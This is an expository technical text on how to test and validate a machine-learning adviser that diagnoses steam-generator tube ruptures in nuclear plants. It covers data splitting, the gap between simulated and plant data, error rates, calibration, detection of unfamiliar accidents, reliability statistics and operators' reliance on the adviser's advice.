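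Dividing the data by run does not fully separate the test data from the training data. Two runs with almost the same break size are nearly identical, so a model trained on one has, in effect, seen the other. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and reports the one with the best test score has used the test data to choose the model. The IAEA notes that developers can also train on published benchmarks. A licensee can protect itself by withholding a set of accident runs from the supplier and running the final test itself.

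### From simulator to plant

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, name three barriers to using diagnosis models in the field: events outside the training data, instrument faults, and differences between simulator data and plant data.

A simulator solves simplified equations for an idealised plant whose pumps never wear. Even reactors of the same design differ in their normal readings, how far those readings move during a fault, and how long they take to recover. Real crews also intervene at slightly different times, whereas simulated runs often contain no human action or the same action every time.

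Plants record many ordinary events, such as start-ups, power changes and unplanned shutdowns. Engineers can reproduce one of these on the simulator from the same starting conditions and compare the curves for each instrument. They can also train a separate program to tell simulator data from plant data. The two sources are hard to distinguish if this program does no better than guessing, but if it is right 95% of the time, they differ in some consistent way that the diagnosis model may have learned to rely on.

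The most direct measure of how well a model trained on simulated faults will work in a real plant is the drop in its accuracy when it diagnoses the same faults in plant data. For tube ruptures, there are too few real cases to calculate this drop. Cho and Lee, in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, warn that differences between simulated and plant data may degrade performance in real plants, but the warning does not quantify the effect. One substitute is to test the model on a simulator that another team built with different software. Another is to shift and stretch the simulated readings by the amounts engineers found when they compared simulated and plant data for ordinary events. Both tests show whether the model is sensitive to differences of a plausible size, but not what the differences would be in a real rupture.

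Developers can also try to align simulated data with real operating data. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes work that did this and could then detect disturbances and estimate their location. This alignment corrects for differences that are visible in normal operation, but it cannot confirm that the simulator models accidents correctly, because it uses no accident data.

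### What synthetic data can add

Developers can create synthetic data by running simulations, altering real recordings (for example, by enlarging a fault), or training a generative model to produce examples that resemble real ones. *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025) surveys the generative approach and cites work on generated fault data for bearings in nuclear plants.

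Synthetic data can include accidents that no one would cause deliberately, at every break size and power level, with exactly known labels. The IAEA also sees a use for synthetic data in stress tests under conditions too dangerous to create in a plant. However, the data are limited to the behavior built into the model that generates them. For example, a generative model trained on recordings of eleven real faults can produce ten thousand variations of those faults, but these will not include a twelfth fault that behaves differently. The variations are also no more independent than the eleven original recordings.

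The IAEA accepts field data, laboratory data and artificial data for training. For testing, it prefers field data, accepts laboratory data with a technical argument that they apply, and regards artificial data as not ideal without a stronger justification. That justification should include reasonable assurance that the model is not responding to artefacts of the way the data were made. If the test set mixes these sources, the IAEA wants a separate score for the field data.

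The tube-rupture adviser is harder to validate than an adviser for pumps or valves, because nearly all its test data will be artificial. Pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records.

### A test with real plant data

In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble used records of a minor fault at Hope Creek, a reactor in New Jersey. Debris had clogged the screen of a pump in the cooling-water system, which is not a safety system. They took ten-day samples of 69 signals from the early months of 2014 and 2018. The 2014 set had 7 samples with a clogged screen and 23 healthy ones, and the 2018 set had 4 with a clogged screen and 18 healthy ones.

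Because there were so few faults, the researchers trained three detectors on healthy samples only, so that each would flag anything abnormal. All three did extremely well on new samples from the same year as their training data. The researchers then tested the detectors trained on 2014 data on samples from 2018. A standard statistical method did worst. An autoencoder, a network that compresses the signals and flags samples it cannot rebuild accurately, classified most of the healthy samples correctly but had trouble detecting the clogged screens. The third detector, which measures how far a sample lies from the centre of the healthy ones, classified every sample correctly after the researchers adjusted its alarm threshold.

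If they chose the new threshold by looking at the 2018 answers, the 2018 data were no longer an independent test. A plant would have to know how to reset the threshold before the next fault, and this plant had only four faults to base it on.

The samples raise another difficulty. Each faulty sample runs from five days before the maintenance report to five days after it, while the healthy samples come from periods without any maintenance. The detectors may have responded partly to the cleaning job and not to the clogged screen. Half of each sample would also arrive too late to serve as a warning. Still, the failure of two detectors out of three is informative. The plant, the pump and the fault were the same, and four years were enough to undo an excellent test result. (How sites watch for such changes after installation belongs with the evidence from working plants.)

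### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix shows what kinds of mistakes a model makes. Each row is a true condition, each column is one of the model's answers, and each cell counts how often the model gave that answer for that condition. The figures below are invented for the tube-rupture adviser and assume 100 simulated runs of each accident.

| What really happened | "Rupture in A" | "Rupture in B" | "Leak inside containment" | Blank |
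|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture in A | 93 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rupture in B | 3 | 94 | 1 | 2 |
| Leak inside containment | 1 | 1 | 96 | 2 |

The adviser is right in 283 of 300 runs, an accuracy of 94.3%. It misses six of the 200 ruptures by staying blank or showing a leak, and raises two false rupture alarms during leaks. In seven more ruptures, it names the wrong generator, which is the most dangerous error. If the developer merged the two kinds of rupture into one category, those seven errors would be counted as correct and the accuracy would rise to 96.7%.

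*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) presents SCOPE, a program that diagnoses accidents and is meant to recognise when one is unlike any in its training data. Its developer trained it on four families of accident from a public dataset of simulations: loss of coolant, tube rupture, steam line break and feedwater line break. The developer divided the data by run, which avoids the shuffling problem, but counted tube ruptures in loop A and loop B as one family, reasoning that emergency procedures are organised more around the type of fault than its exact location. The score therefore does not show whether the program can tell which steam generator is damaged.

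Five versions of SCOPE, trained from different random starting points, identified the right family in an average of 95.2% of 143 test runs. Four scored at least 98%, so the fifth scored no more than 84%. A licensee would install only one version, so it needs the test results for that version.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an algorithm's performance when one outcome is rare. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework* (2024) uses a database of US plant reports in which 212 describe events that could start an accident during a shutdown and 10,716 do not. A program that labelled every report "no" would be 98.1% accurate but find none of the 212.

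### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The adviser detects 99% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases:

- 100 have the fault. The adviser detects 99 and misses 1.
- 99,900 do not have it. The adviser raises a false alarm in 999 of them.

There are 1,098 alarms and only 99 are real, which is about 9%. In general, if p is the share of cases with the fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

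dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Improving detection to 100% would hardly change the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real.

The result also depends on when the adviser runs. If it starts only after the reactor has shut down with signs of a leak, perhaps one case in ten is a tube rupture. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 92% of its alarms would then be real. SCOPE is designed to run after such a trigger, not during normal operation. An adviser that instead made a fresh assessment every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day at a 1% false-alarm rate, and operators would soon have good reason to ignore it.

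A blank screen is much more reliable in this example. Only one of the 98,902 cases without an alarm contains a fault. But that is mostly because the fault is rare, and operators who rely on the blank screen will miss the fault in that one case.

Moving the alarm threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, so the developer and the licensee have to choose a balance. The test report should give both rates at the threshold the plant will use. The number of test cases needed to trust a low rate is a separate statistical question.

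### Checking stated confidence

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, such as "rupture in B, 95%". The confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. To check this, the developer groups the test answers by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. Of 200 answers at 95%, about 190 should be right. If only 170 are, the model is overconfident, and a crew that relies on the stated confidence will give the model's answers too much weight.

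Confidence levels calibrated on a test set may not be accurate in the plant if faults are less common there. Suppose a program detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free cases. Its alarms are correct 99% of the time in a test where half the cases contain the fault, but only 9% of the time when one case in 1,000 does, as in the earlier example. A developer who calibrates the program's stated confidence on the balanced test has to correct it for the actual fault rate, which may itself be uncertain.

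Ordinary classifiers also divide 100% of the probability among the accident types they were trained on, leaving none for any other accident. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model may assign a high probability to one known accident simply because it fits less badly than the others.

### Tests with faulty sensors

Testers can check how faulty instruments affect a model's diagnosis by deliberately corrupting the test data. They take a run the model diagnoses correctly and add noise to one signal, shift it slowly away from the true value, freeze it or remove it. They repeat this for every signal and then for groups that could fail together, such as signals from instruments on the same power supply. For each case, they record whether the diagnosis changed and whether the model's stated confidence fell.

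An obvious test of the tube-rupture adviser is to freeze the radiation monitor on generator B's steam line at its normal value while the pressures and water levels still indicate a rupture. A good adviser would still diagnose the rupture but with less confidence, or flag the diagnosis as uncertain. If it instead reported a leak inside the containment with 97% confidence, that would be worse than giving no diagnosis, because the crew would have no sign that a single instrument had changed the result.

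Some designs include a program that detects faulty sensors and replaces their readings with estimates before the data reach the diagnosis model. Because the program compares signals with past data, it may classify a signal from an unfamiliar accident as a sensor fault and replace the only evidence of the accident with a normal-looking value. The tests should therefore include both failed sensors and unfamiliar accidents, and should count how often the program misclassifies one as the other. Cho and Lee's proposed display shows the results of sensor checks along with the diagnosis, so operators can at least see which readings are in doubt.

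### Accidents missing from the training data

No one can train a model on every accident, so a useful model has to detect when an accident is too unlike its training data for its advice to be reliable. Developers test this by leaving whole types of accident out of the training data and then running the model on them. Leaving out a few runs of each type is not enough, since the model would still have been trained on similar ones.

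SCOPE's method for setting its limit is worth following, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer sets aside 142 runs of familiar accidents. The program gives each a score for how far it strays from the training runs and ranks the scores from low to high. To reject at most 5% of familiar accidents, the limit is the score at place

(142 + 1) × 0.95 = 135.85, rounded up to 136.

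A new accident of a familiar type is equally likely to fall into any of 143 positions relative to the 142 ranked scores. Seven of those positions are above the limit, so the chance of wrongly rejecting the accident is 7/143, or 4.9%. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the new accident comes from the same source as the 142 already ranked. Sensor drift, ageing equipment or operator actions can break that condition in real plants, according to the study. The developer therefore adds a safety margin, which has no guarantee of its own. In the tests, SCOPE wrongly rejected 3.8% of familiar accidents.

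The guarantee covers false alarms only. It does not promise that the program will catch unfamiliar accidents, and the results for these are uneven.

| Accident left out of training | Share recognised as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Sudden loss of electrical load | About 100% |
| Control rods withdrawn or inserted by mistake | About 100% |
| Break in the line that drains water from the reactor circuit | About 100% |
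| Dilution of the neutron-absorbing boron in the reactor water | 8.8% |
| Loss of coolant, tube rupture or feedwater line break, each left out in turn | About 100% |
| Steam line break, left out in turn | 36% |

Boron dilution raises the reactor's power slowly, so no short stretch of data looks unusual. The 8.8% is an average over five trained versions, and its wide spread is consistent with four versions catching none and one catching 44%. Steam line breaks are hard to recognise because they resemble the remaining accident families, especially tube ruptures. A version trained without steam line breaks would classify about two in three as familiar, and could well report a tube rupture that had not happened. The program is weakest when a new accident resembles a known one, and a wrong diagnosis would also be most convincing in those cases.

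A stricter limit on false alarms can leave the program unable to recognise unfamiliar accidents. When the developer asked for a limit of 1% with the safety margin, the method needed 222 set-aside runs and had only 142. With too few runs, the program sets no rejection threshold and rejects nothing, so it meets the false-alarm target but recognises no unfamiliar accidents. SCOPE also needs about five minutes of readings before its first decision, so even its quickest rejection comes after a crew has begun its own diagnosis.

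Other work supports the idea that distance from the training data is a warning sign. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tests a fast model that predicts how an accident will develop. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the model's errors tended to be larger the further a scenario lay from the training data. The researchers use this distance to identify scenarios that should be run on the slower, full physics program. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) tested a system that recommends control actions and predicts their consequences. The system had a 100% true-positive rate in a scenario its training data covered, but many false positives in severe accidents outside that data. A separate checker detected the discrepancy and recommended shutting the reactor down.

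Once tests have shown where a model stops being reliable, the IAEA suggests blocking its use in those conditions or telling operators to take over. If the tube-rupture adviser labelled an event as unfamiliar, the crew would lose little, because the symptom-based procedures work without a diagnosis.

### Testing a model's reasons

A model can give correct answers for the wrong reason. In the 2024 Chinese reactor data, every accident begins after 40 seconds of steady operation. A model given elapsed time as an input could use it to distinguish faults from normal running perfectly in this data, but would fail in a real plant, where faults can begin at any time. Explanation methods are meant to reveal such shortcuts by estimating how much each input contributed to an answer.

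One common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. For example, a model might have two inputs, the radiation reading and the water level in generator B. With neither input, its confidence in a rupture is 10%. With radiation alone it is 60%, with the water level alone 30%, and with both 90%. Radiation adds 50 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The level adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 25. Together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 90%. With many inputs, the method averages over all possible orders, or over a sample of them.

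Other methods explain a model's output using values from inside the model. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), which describes part of a diagnostic system for a real reactor, uses attention, the weights the model gives to different parts of its input.

These figures describe the model, not the accident. A high value for radiation means that the model's answer depended on that reading, whether or not the reading was correct. The explanation can also misdescribe the model. It is faithful if it names the inputs that drove the answer. To check this, testers can replace the top-ranked reading with its normal value and rerun the model. If the explanation is faithful, the model's confidence should fall further than when they replace a randomly chosen reading. The result may mean little, though, because a rupture with normal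 radiation and every other reading abnormal may be physically impossible. Testers can also scramble the model's learned weights. If the explanation hardly changes, it did not depend on what the model had learned.

A stronger test uses cases where the cause is known. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) applies an explanation method to reactor signals that an attacker has replaced with old recordings. Because the false signals are known in advance, evaluators can count how often the explanation identifies them. Success would show that the method can find a planted fault of that kind, but not that it correctly explains a tube-rupture diagnosis.

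An explanation can be unreliable even if an engineer finds it sensible or two models produce the same one. In the Hope Creek study, Ifeanyi and Coble ranked the signals that mattered most to the autoencoder and to the detector that later worked on the 2018 data. The two rankings had the same top five signals in the same order and shared eight of the top ten. Yet the autoencoder had trouble with the next set of faults, while the other detector did not. The researchers suggest that the signals that made the difference were further down the rankings.

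Explanations are more useful for finding faults in a model than for showing that it has none. If an explanation ranks elapsed time as the most influential input, the developer knows what to remove and can test again. But even if radiation and water level rank highest, the model may depend on something the ranking does not show, so the licensee still needs to test it on new accidents and damaged signals. Only experiments with operators can show whether explanations help a supervisor in the control room.

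## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose the licensee withholds 299 simulated accidents from the supplier, runs the tube-rupture adviser on them and finds no errors. The adviser might still make mistakes, but a high error rate would probably have produced at least one error. The licensee can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error probability is below 1 in 100.

Software errors can be given a probability even though software does not wear out as a pump does. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's answer to any given input is either right or wrong. The uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive. The adviser's error probability is therefore the share of cases it gets wrong, weighted by how often each case would occur in real use.

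### A test without errors

If the error probability is p, the adviser gets one case right with probability 1 − p and n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 299, this is 4.95%. An adviser with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of cases needed:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

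For small p, this is close to 3/p. If the adviser makes one error, the test has to be longer, because the calculation must also include the n ways of making exactly one error:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

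With one error in 299 cases, the licensee can claim only that the error probability is below about 1.6%. The licensee has to set the rule for extending the test before testing starts. If it instead added 174 cases after seeing the error, and claimed 1% if they were all correct, an adviser with a 1% error rate could pass on either the original or the extended test, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%.

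Good advisers can also struggle to get a perfect score. An adviser with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-case test only 22% of the time. An adviser with an error rate of 0.1% would still fail about one time in four. A longer test that allows a few errors reduces both the risk of rejecting a good adviser and the risk of accepting a bad one.

Suppliers may want to fix each error and start the count again. If the fixes don't change the error rate, an adviser with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh 299-case tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that restarting is less conservative than keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assuming that the fix has not changed the software's reliability.

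### Comparing the adviser with a crew

Showing that an adviser is better than a crew usually takes more cases than showing that its error rate is below a fixed limit, because both error rates are uncertain. Suppose crews misdiagnose 2% of accidents and the adviser 1%. If each diagnoses n different accidents, the crews should make 0.01n more errors. Chance makes this gap vary, with a standard deviation of

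√(n × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99)) = √(0.0295n).

Under the usual 5% two-sided rule, the observed gap counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For the trial to succeed 80% of the time, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.01n equal to 2.80 × √(0.0295n) gives

n = 2.80² × 0.0295 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 in each group.

The crews would make about 46 errors and the adviser about 23. The Korean simulator records from 2017 to 2019 contain 37 tube ruptures, and at that rate, recording 2,300 of them would take nearly 190 years.

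Pairing can reduce the number. The crew and the adviser diagnose the same accidents, without the crew seeing the adviser's answer. Accidents that both get right or both get wrong do not show which is better, so the comparison depends on those where only one is wrong. If d is the share of such accidents, the number needed is

n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.01²))² / 0.01².

| Where the adviser's errors fall | Share where only one is wrong | Shared accidents needed |
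|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the crews' errors | 2.96% | about 2,300 |
| Half on accidents the crews also get wrong | 2% | about 1,570 |
| All on accidents the crews also get wrong | 1% | about 780 |

Pairing halves the number of accidents the testers have to prepare, from 4,600 to 2,300, even when the errors are unrelated. It reduces the crews' workload only if the errors overlap, and overlap makes the adviser less useful for catching the crews' mistakes.

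A licensee might accept an adviser that is only as good as its crews, but a small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the two are equally good. If the adviser and the crews each make no errors in 50 cases, either could still have an error rate of almost 6%. If both actually err 1% of the time, showing that the adviser is at most one percentage point worse takes about 1,200 cases in each group, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

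### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble real use, that the scoring is correct, and that the adviser does not change.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on where it is used, and that nobody could yet predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose the adviser is wrong in 5% of ruptures with a failed radiation monitor and 0.1% of the rest. If one real rupture in ten involves a failed monitor, its overall error rate is 0.59%. If only one rupture in a hundred in the test set involves a failed monitor, the expected error rate in testing is 0.15%. The testers can correct for this by measuring the error rate for each kind of rupture and weighting it by how often that kind occurs, but for accidents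 that hardly ever happen, they have to guess the weights.

A learned model's errors may not be independent, because a model that gets one case wrong may get similar cases wrong too. ONR's 2021 report gives an example from software that tracks objects in video. The objects were in view for about 240 frames each on average, and one of the better programs missed 24% of all their appearances. It failed to track 22% of the objects for more than 80% of their time in view. Hardly any objects would have gone untracked for that long if the misses had been independent, so the program seems to have missed the same objects repeatedly.

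Thousands of variants of one simulated accident have the same problem. Suppose a supplier takes ten accidents, makes 300 slight variations of each and reports 3,000 runs without an error. Survey statisticians have a formula for clustered data like this, which gives a rough idea of how many independent cases the runs are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variants per accident and ρ measures how alike the results are within one accident, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0, the supplier has 3,000 independent cases and can claim an error rate below 0.1%. With ρ = 0.1, it has about 97 and can claim only 3%. With ρ = 1, it has ten, and the limit is 26%. A test with no errors cannot show how errors cluster, so the supplier has to justify its value of ρ some other way. Variants are still useful for finding the break size at which a diagnosis changes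 from right to wrong, but a low error rate needs evidence from more kinds of accident.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is now about the test harness, which feeds in the cases, and the oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle accepts "rupture" without checking which generator the adviser named, even a million cases won't show how often the adviser names the wrong one, which is the most dangerous error. The records also need to show what kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives separate confidence bounds for assessors who know whether failures were misses or false alarms and for those who do not.

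A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time without a new fault appearing. Even successful fixes bring less and less benefit, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In their example of a command and control system, testers had to run the software nearly twelve times as long to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. Retraining can change an AI adviser unpredictably, so a cautious licensee would run a full new test afterwards and keep the old errors on record.

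### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini, like Butler and Finelli, wrote about systems whose failure could kill many people, such as aircraft flight controls. Regulators wanted a failure probability of around one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight. If a system just met that target, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

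Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If an observer starts with no knowledge and sees the system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. An observer would therefore need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more.

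Engineers often make hardware more reliable by installing several copies of a part, so Butler and Finelli ask whether several separately written programs could do the same for software. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours and the system fails only if at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But if the programs share a weakness and fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A licensee that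 buys a second AI model as a cross-check should expect the two models to share failures in the same way, especially if both learned from the same simulator.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are rarely used and quick to test. The tube-rupture adviser may qualify, because it gives one diagnosis per accident. If a simulator takes a minute per run, 29,956 runs take about three weeks. It is harder to devise 29,956 accidents that are different enough to count as independent, and to know the correct diagnosis for each.

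### Settling for a modest claim

The licensee can avoid the problem by not needing such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft UK nuclear guidance from 1991, which never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Separate systems then have to provide the rest of the plant's protection. Some readers thought Littlewood and Strigini had proposed 1 in 10,000 as a limit for all software, which the two denied in 2011. The lowest failure probability a licensee can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

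A modest reliability claim may be enough where people also make many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. Similarly, a diagnostic adviser with an error rate just below 1% could be worth having if crews misdiagnose 2% of accidents, but nobody has measured the crews' error rate well enough to know whether they do.

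In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and rejects the view that measurement is hopeless. Measurement matters because UK law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and a licensee that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce them.

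### What earlier evidence can add

The licensee usually has evidence besides the test, which may include how the supplier built the adviser, how the supplier's earlier products performed and what reviewers found. Bayesian analysis can include this evidence in the prior belief about the error probability. If the licensee starts by treating every error probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, that prior contains so little information that the number of error-free cases needed for the 1% claim falls only from 299 to 298.

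A more favourable prior saves more testing, but the licensee has to justify it. Suppose all ten of a supplier's previous products met their reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), which assumes no prior knowledge of the supplier, gives a probability of 11/12 that the next product will too. That leaves an 8% chance that it will not, even if it is as similar to the old products as they are to each other. An AI adviser from a company that previously made conventional control software would not be that similar to the company's earlier products.

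Another approach is to argue that the software may have no faults at all. Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, writes the probability of surviving n uses without failure as

P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the failure probability per use if there are faults. The first term does not shrink however long the system runs. This can help with a small program that engineers can check line by line, but a learned diagnosis model almost certainly gets some plausible input wrong.

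Assessors often cannot describe their prior beliefs in full. They might be able to defend "we are 90% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000" but not say how the other 10% is spread. ONR's 2021 report describes a method for such cases, called conservative Bayesian inference. It uses the prior that gives the worst result after the test, out of all those consistent with the stated belief. According to the report, this is compatible with ONR's existing principles, which include a margin of conservatism to allow for uncertainty.

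In one example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the method requires between about 47,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands, depending on the claim. When the evidence is weak, the confidence it justifies can be zero. The paper defends this result on the grounds that the assessor's stated beliefs and test results have not ruled out the bad case. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, writing about autonomous vehicles, say it is still an open question how to combine test results with other verification evidence in practice.

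### What doubt does to a claim

A licensee can do all of this correctly and still rely on a false assumption. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses an example based on statistical testing of nuclear systems to separate doubt due to chance from doubt about whether the reasoning holds. More test cases reduce the doubt due to chance but may not reveal a false assumption.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to include this second doubt in the estimate. If the licensee has confidence c that the failure probability is at most q, and believes it can be no worse than w if that claim is wrong, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

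cq + (1 − c)w.

Suppose the licensee is 99% confident that the adviser's error probability is no more than 1 in 10,000 but can say nothing about the other 1%. It then has to assume that the adviser would always be wrong, so w = 1:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 100.

Improving the main claim to 1 in a million would leave the result at about 1 in 100. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% instead would improve the result to about 1 in 900.

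An adviser that makes no errors on the simulator could still be wrong in every real rupture because of one wiring mistake. If an installer swaps the signals from generators A and B, the adviser will name the wrong generator each time.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, apply this reasoning to the approval of critical systems in general. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where an accepted safety claim proved wrong in service. During early operation, the failure probability one can reasonably claim is much higher than the one regulators accepted, and it depends heavily on the chance that the accepted claim is wrong. It falls as the system runs without accidents or other surprises.

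They also recommend evidence for a weaker, fall-back claim. If the licensee could show that the adviser would be wrong no more than 1 time in 100 even if its main claim failed, the calculation would become

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000.

This is fifty times better than before, although the main claim has not changed. The back-up evidence has to survive whatever made the main claim fail. Tracing each signal from the generator to the adviser's screen would reveal the swapped signals, which more simulator runs would not. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that regulators are right to welcome such back-up evidence, even though it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. It helps most at the start, and less as good experience accumulates.

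*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, develops a method for calculating how fast that experience helps. As successes accumulate, it is no longer believable that the system always fails, so the worst case becomes the failure rate that would do the most harm while still fitting the record. For the adviser, with 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and no fall-back claim, ten correct diagnoses in real use would improve the limit from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200, and a hundred would improve it to about 1 in 7,300. But a plant is unlikely to have even ten tube ruptures in its lifetime, so the licensee would have to remove most of the doubt before the first one.

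## What happens when operators follow or check AI advice

The tests described so far score the adviser's own answers, but the crew decides what to do with them. It can accept a wrong diagnosis or reject a right one, and the chance of a wrong decision is the sum of the two:

joint error = P(AI wrong) × P(person accepts wrong advice) + P(AI right) × P(person errs despite right advice).

Suppose the tube-rupture adviser is wrong 2% of the time. The supervisor accepts 60% of its wrong diagnoses and wrongly overrules 1% of its right ones. The joint error is then

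0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218, or about 2.2%.

The supervisor's checking has raised the error rate slightly, from the adviser's own 2% to 2.18%. Rejecting wrong diagnoses prevents errors in 0.8% of all cases, but rejecting right ones causes errors in 0.98%. Whether the plant gains from the adviser depends on how often crews misdiagnosed accidents without it. If they misdiagnosed 5%, errors have fallen by more than half. If they misdiagnosed 2%, errors have risen slightly.

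The table varies these invented figures.

| Case | AI wrong | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overruled | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2% | 60% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Crew follows everything | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Crew checks better | 2% | 20% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Better adviser, same crew | 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Better adviser, more trusting crew | 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% |

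Halving the adviser's error rate reduces the joint error by only a quarter, and about half of that reduction disappears if the crew comes to trust the better adviser more. The formula also slightly understates the joint error because it counts every rejected wrong diagnosis as a correct decision, when a supervisor who rejects "generator B" may still settle on the wrong fault.

An independent check does much better. Suppose the adviser errs 2% of the time, and a person who errs 5% of the time makes a diagnosis without seeing the screen. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of cases. However, they will disagree in 6.8% of cases, which someone has to resolve. If one in ten of these is resolved wrongly, the total error rate is about 0.8%. Their errors may also be related, because some accidents are hard for both to diagnose. If the person errs in half of the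 cases that the adviser gets wrong, both are wrong in 1% of cases.

### Experiments with nuclear operators

In spring 1991, operators at the Halden laboratory in Norway tried out an early diagnostic adviser, DISKET, on a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor. DISKET came from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute and used rules rather than machine learning. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators who had DISKET made better diagnoses. They also went directly to a narrow set of possibilities, while operators without it searched more widely and with less focus.

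A narrow search saves time when the system is right. But in the later accident with two leaking generators, operators who went straight to the large rupture could easily have stopped searching and missed the leak in the other generator.

In *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994) started from the view that a support system could improve or worsen operators' performance. It could leave them with nothing to do except follow its advice, or give them one more system to understand and check. They built a monitoring and diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant and compared operators who used it with a control group in a model of an ordinary control room. The aided operators did better on malfunctions that had several causes or that they had not practised in training. This result is encouraging because training and procedures help least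 with these malfunctions.

Students have shown similar gains. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2012. Thirty-two graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

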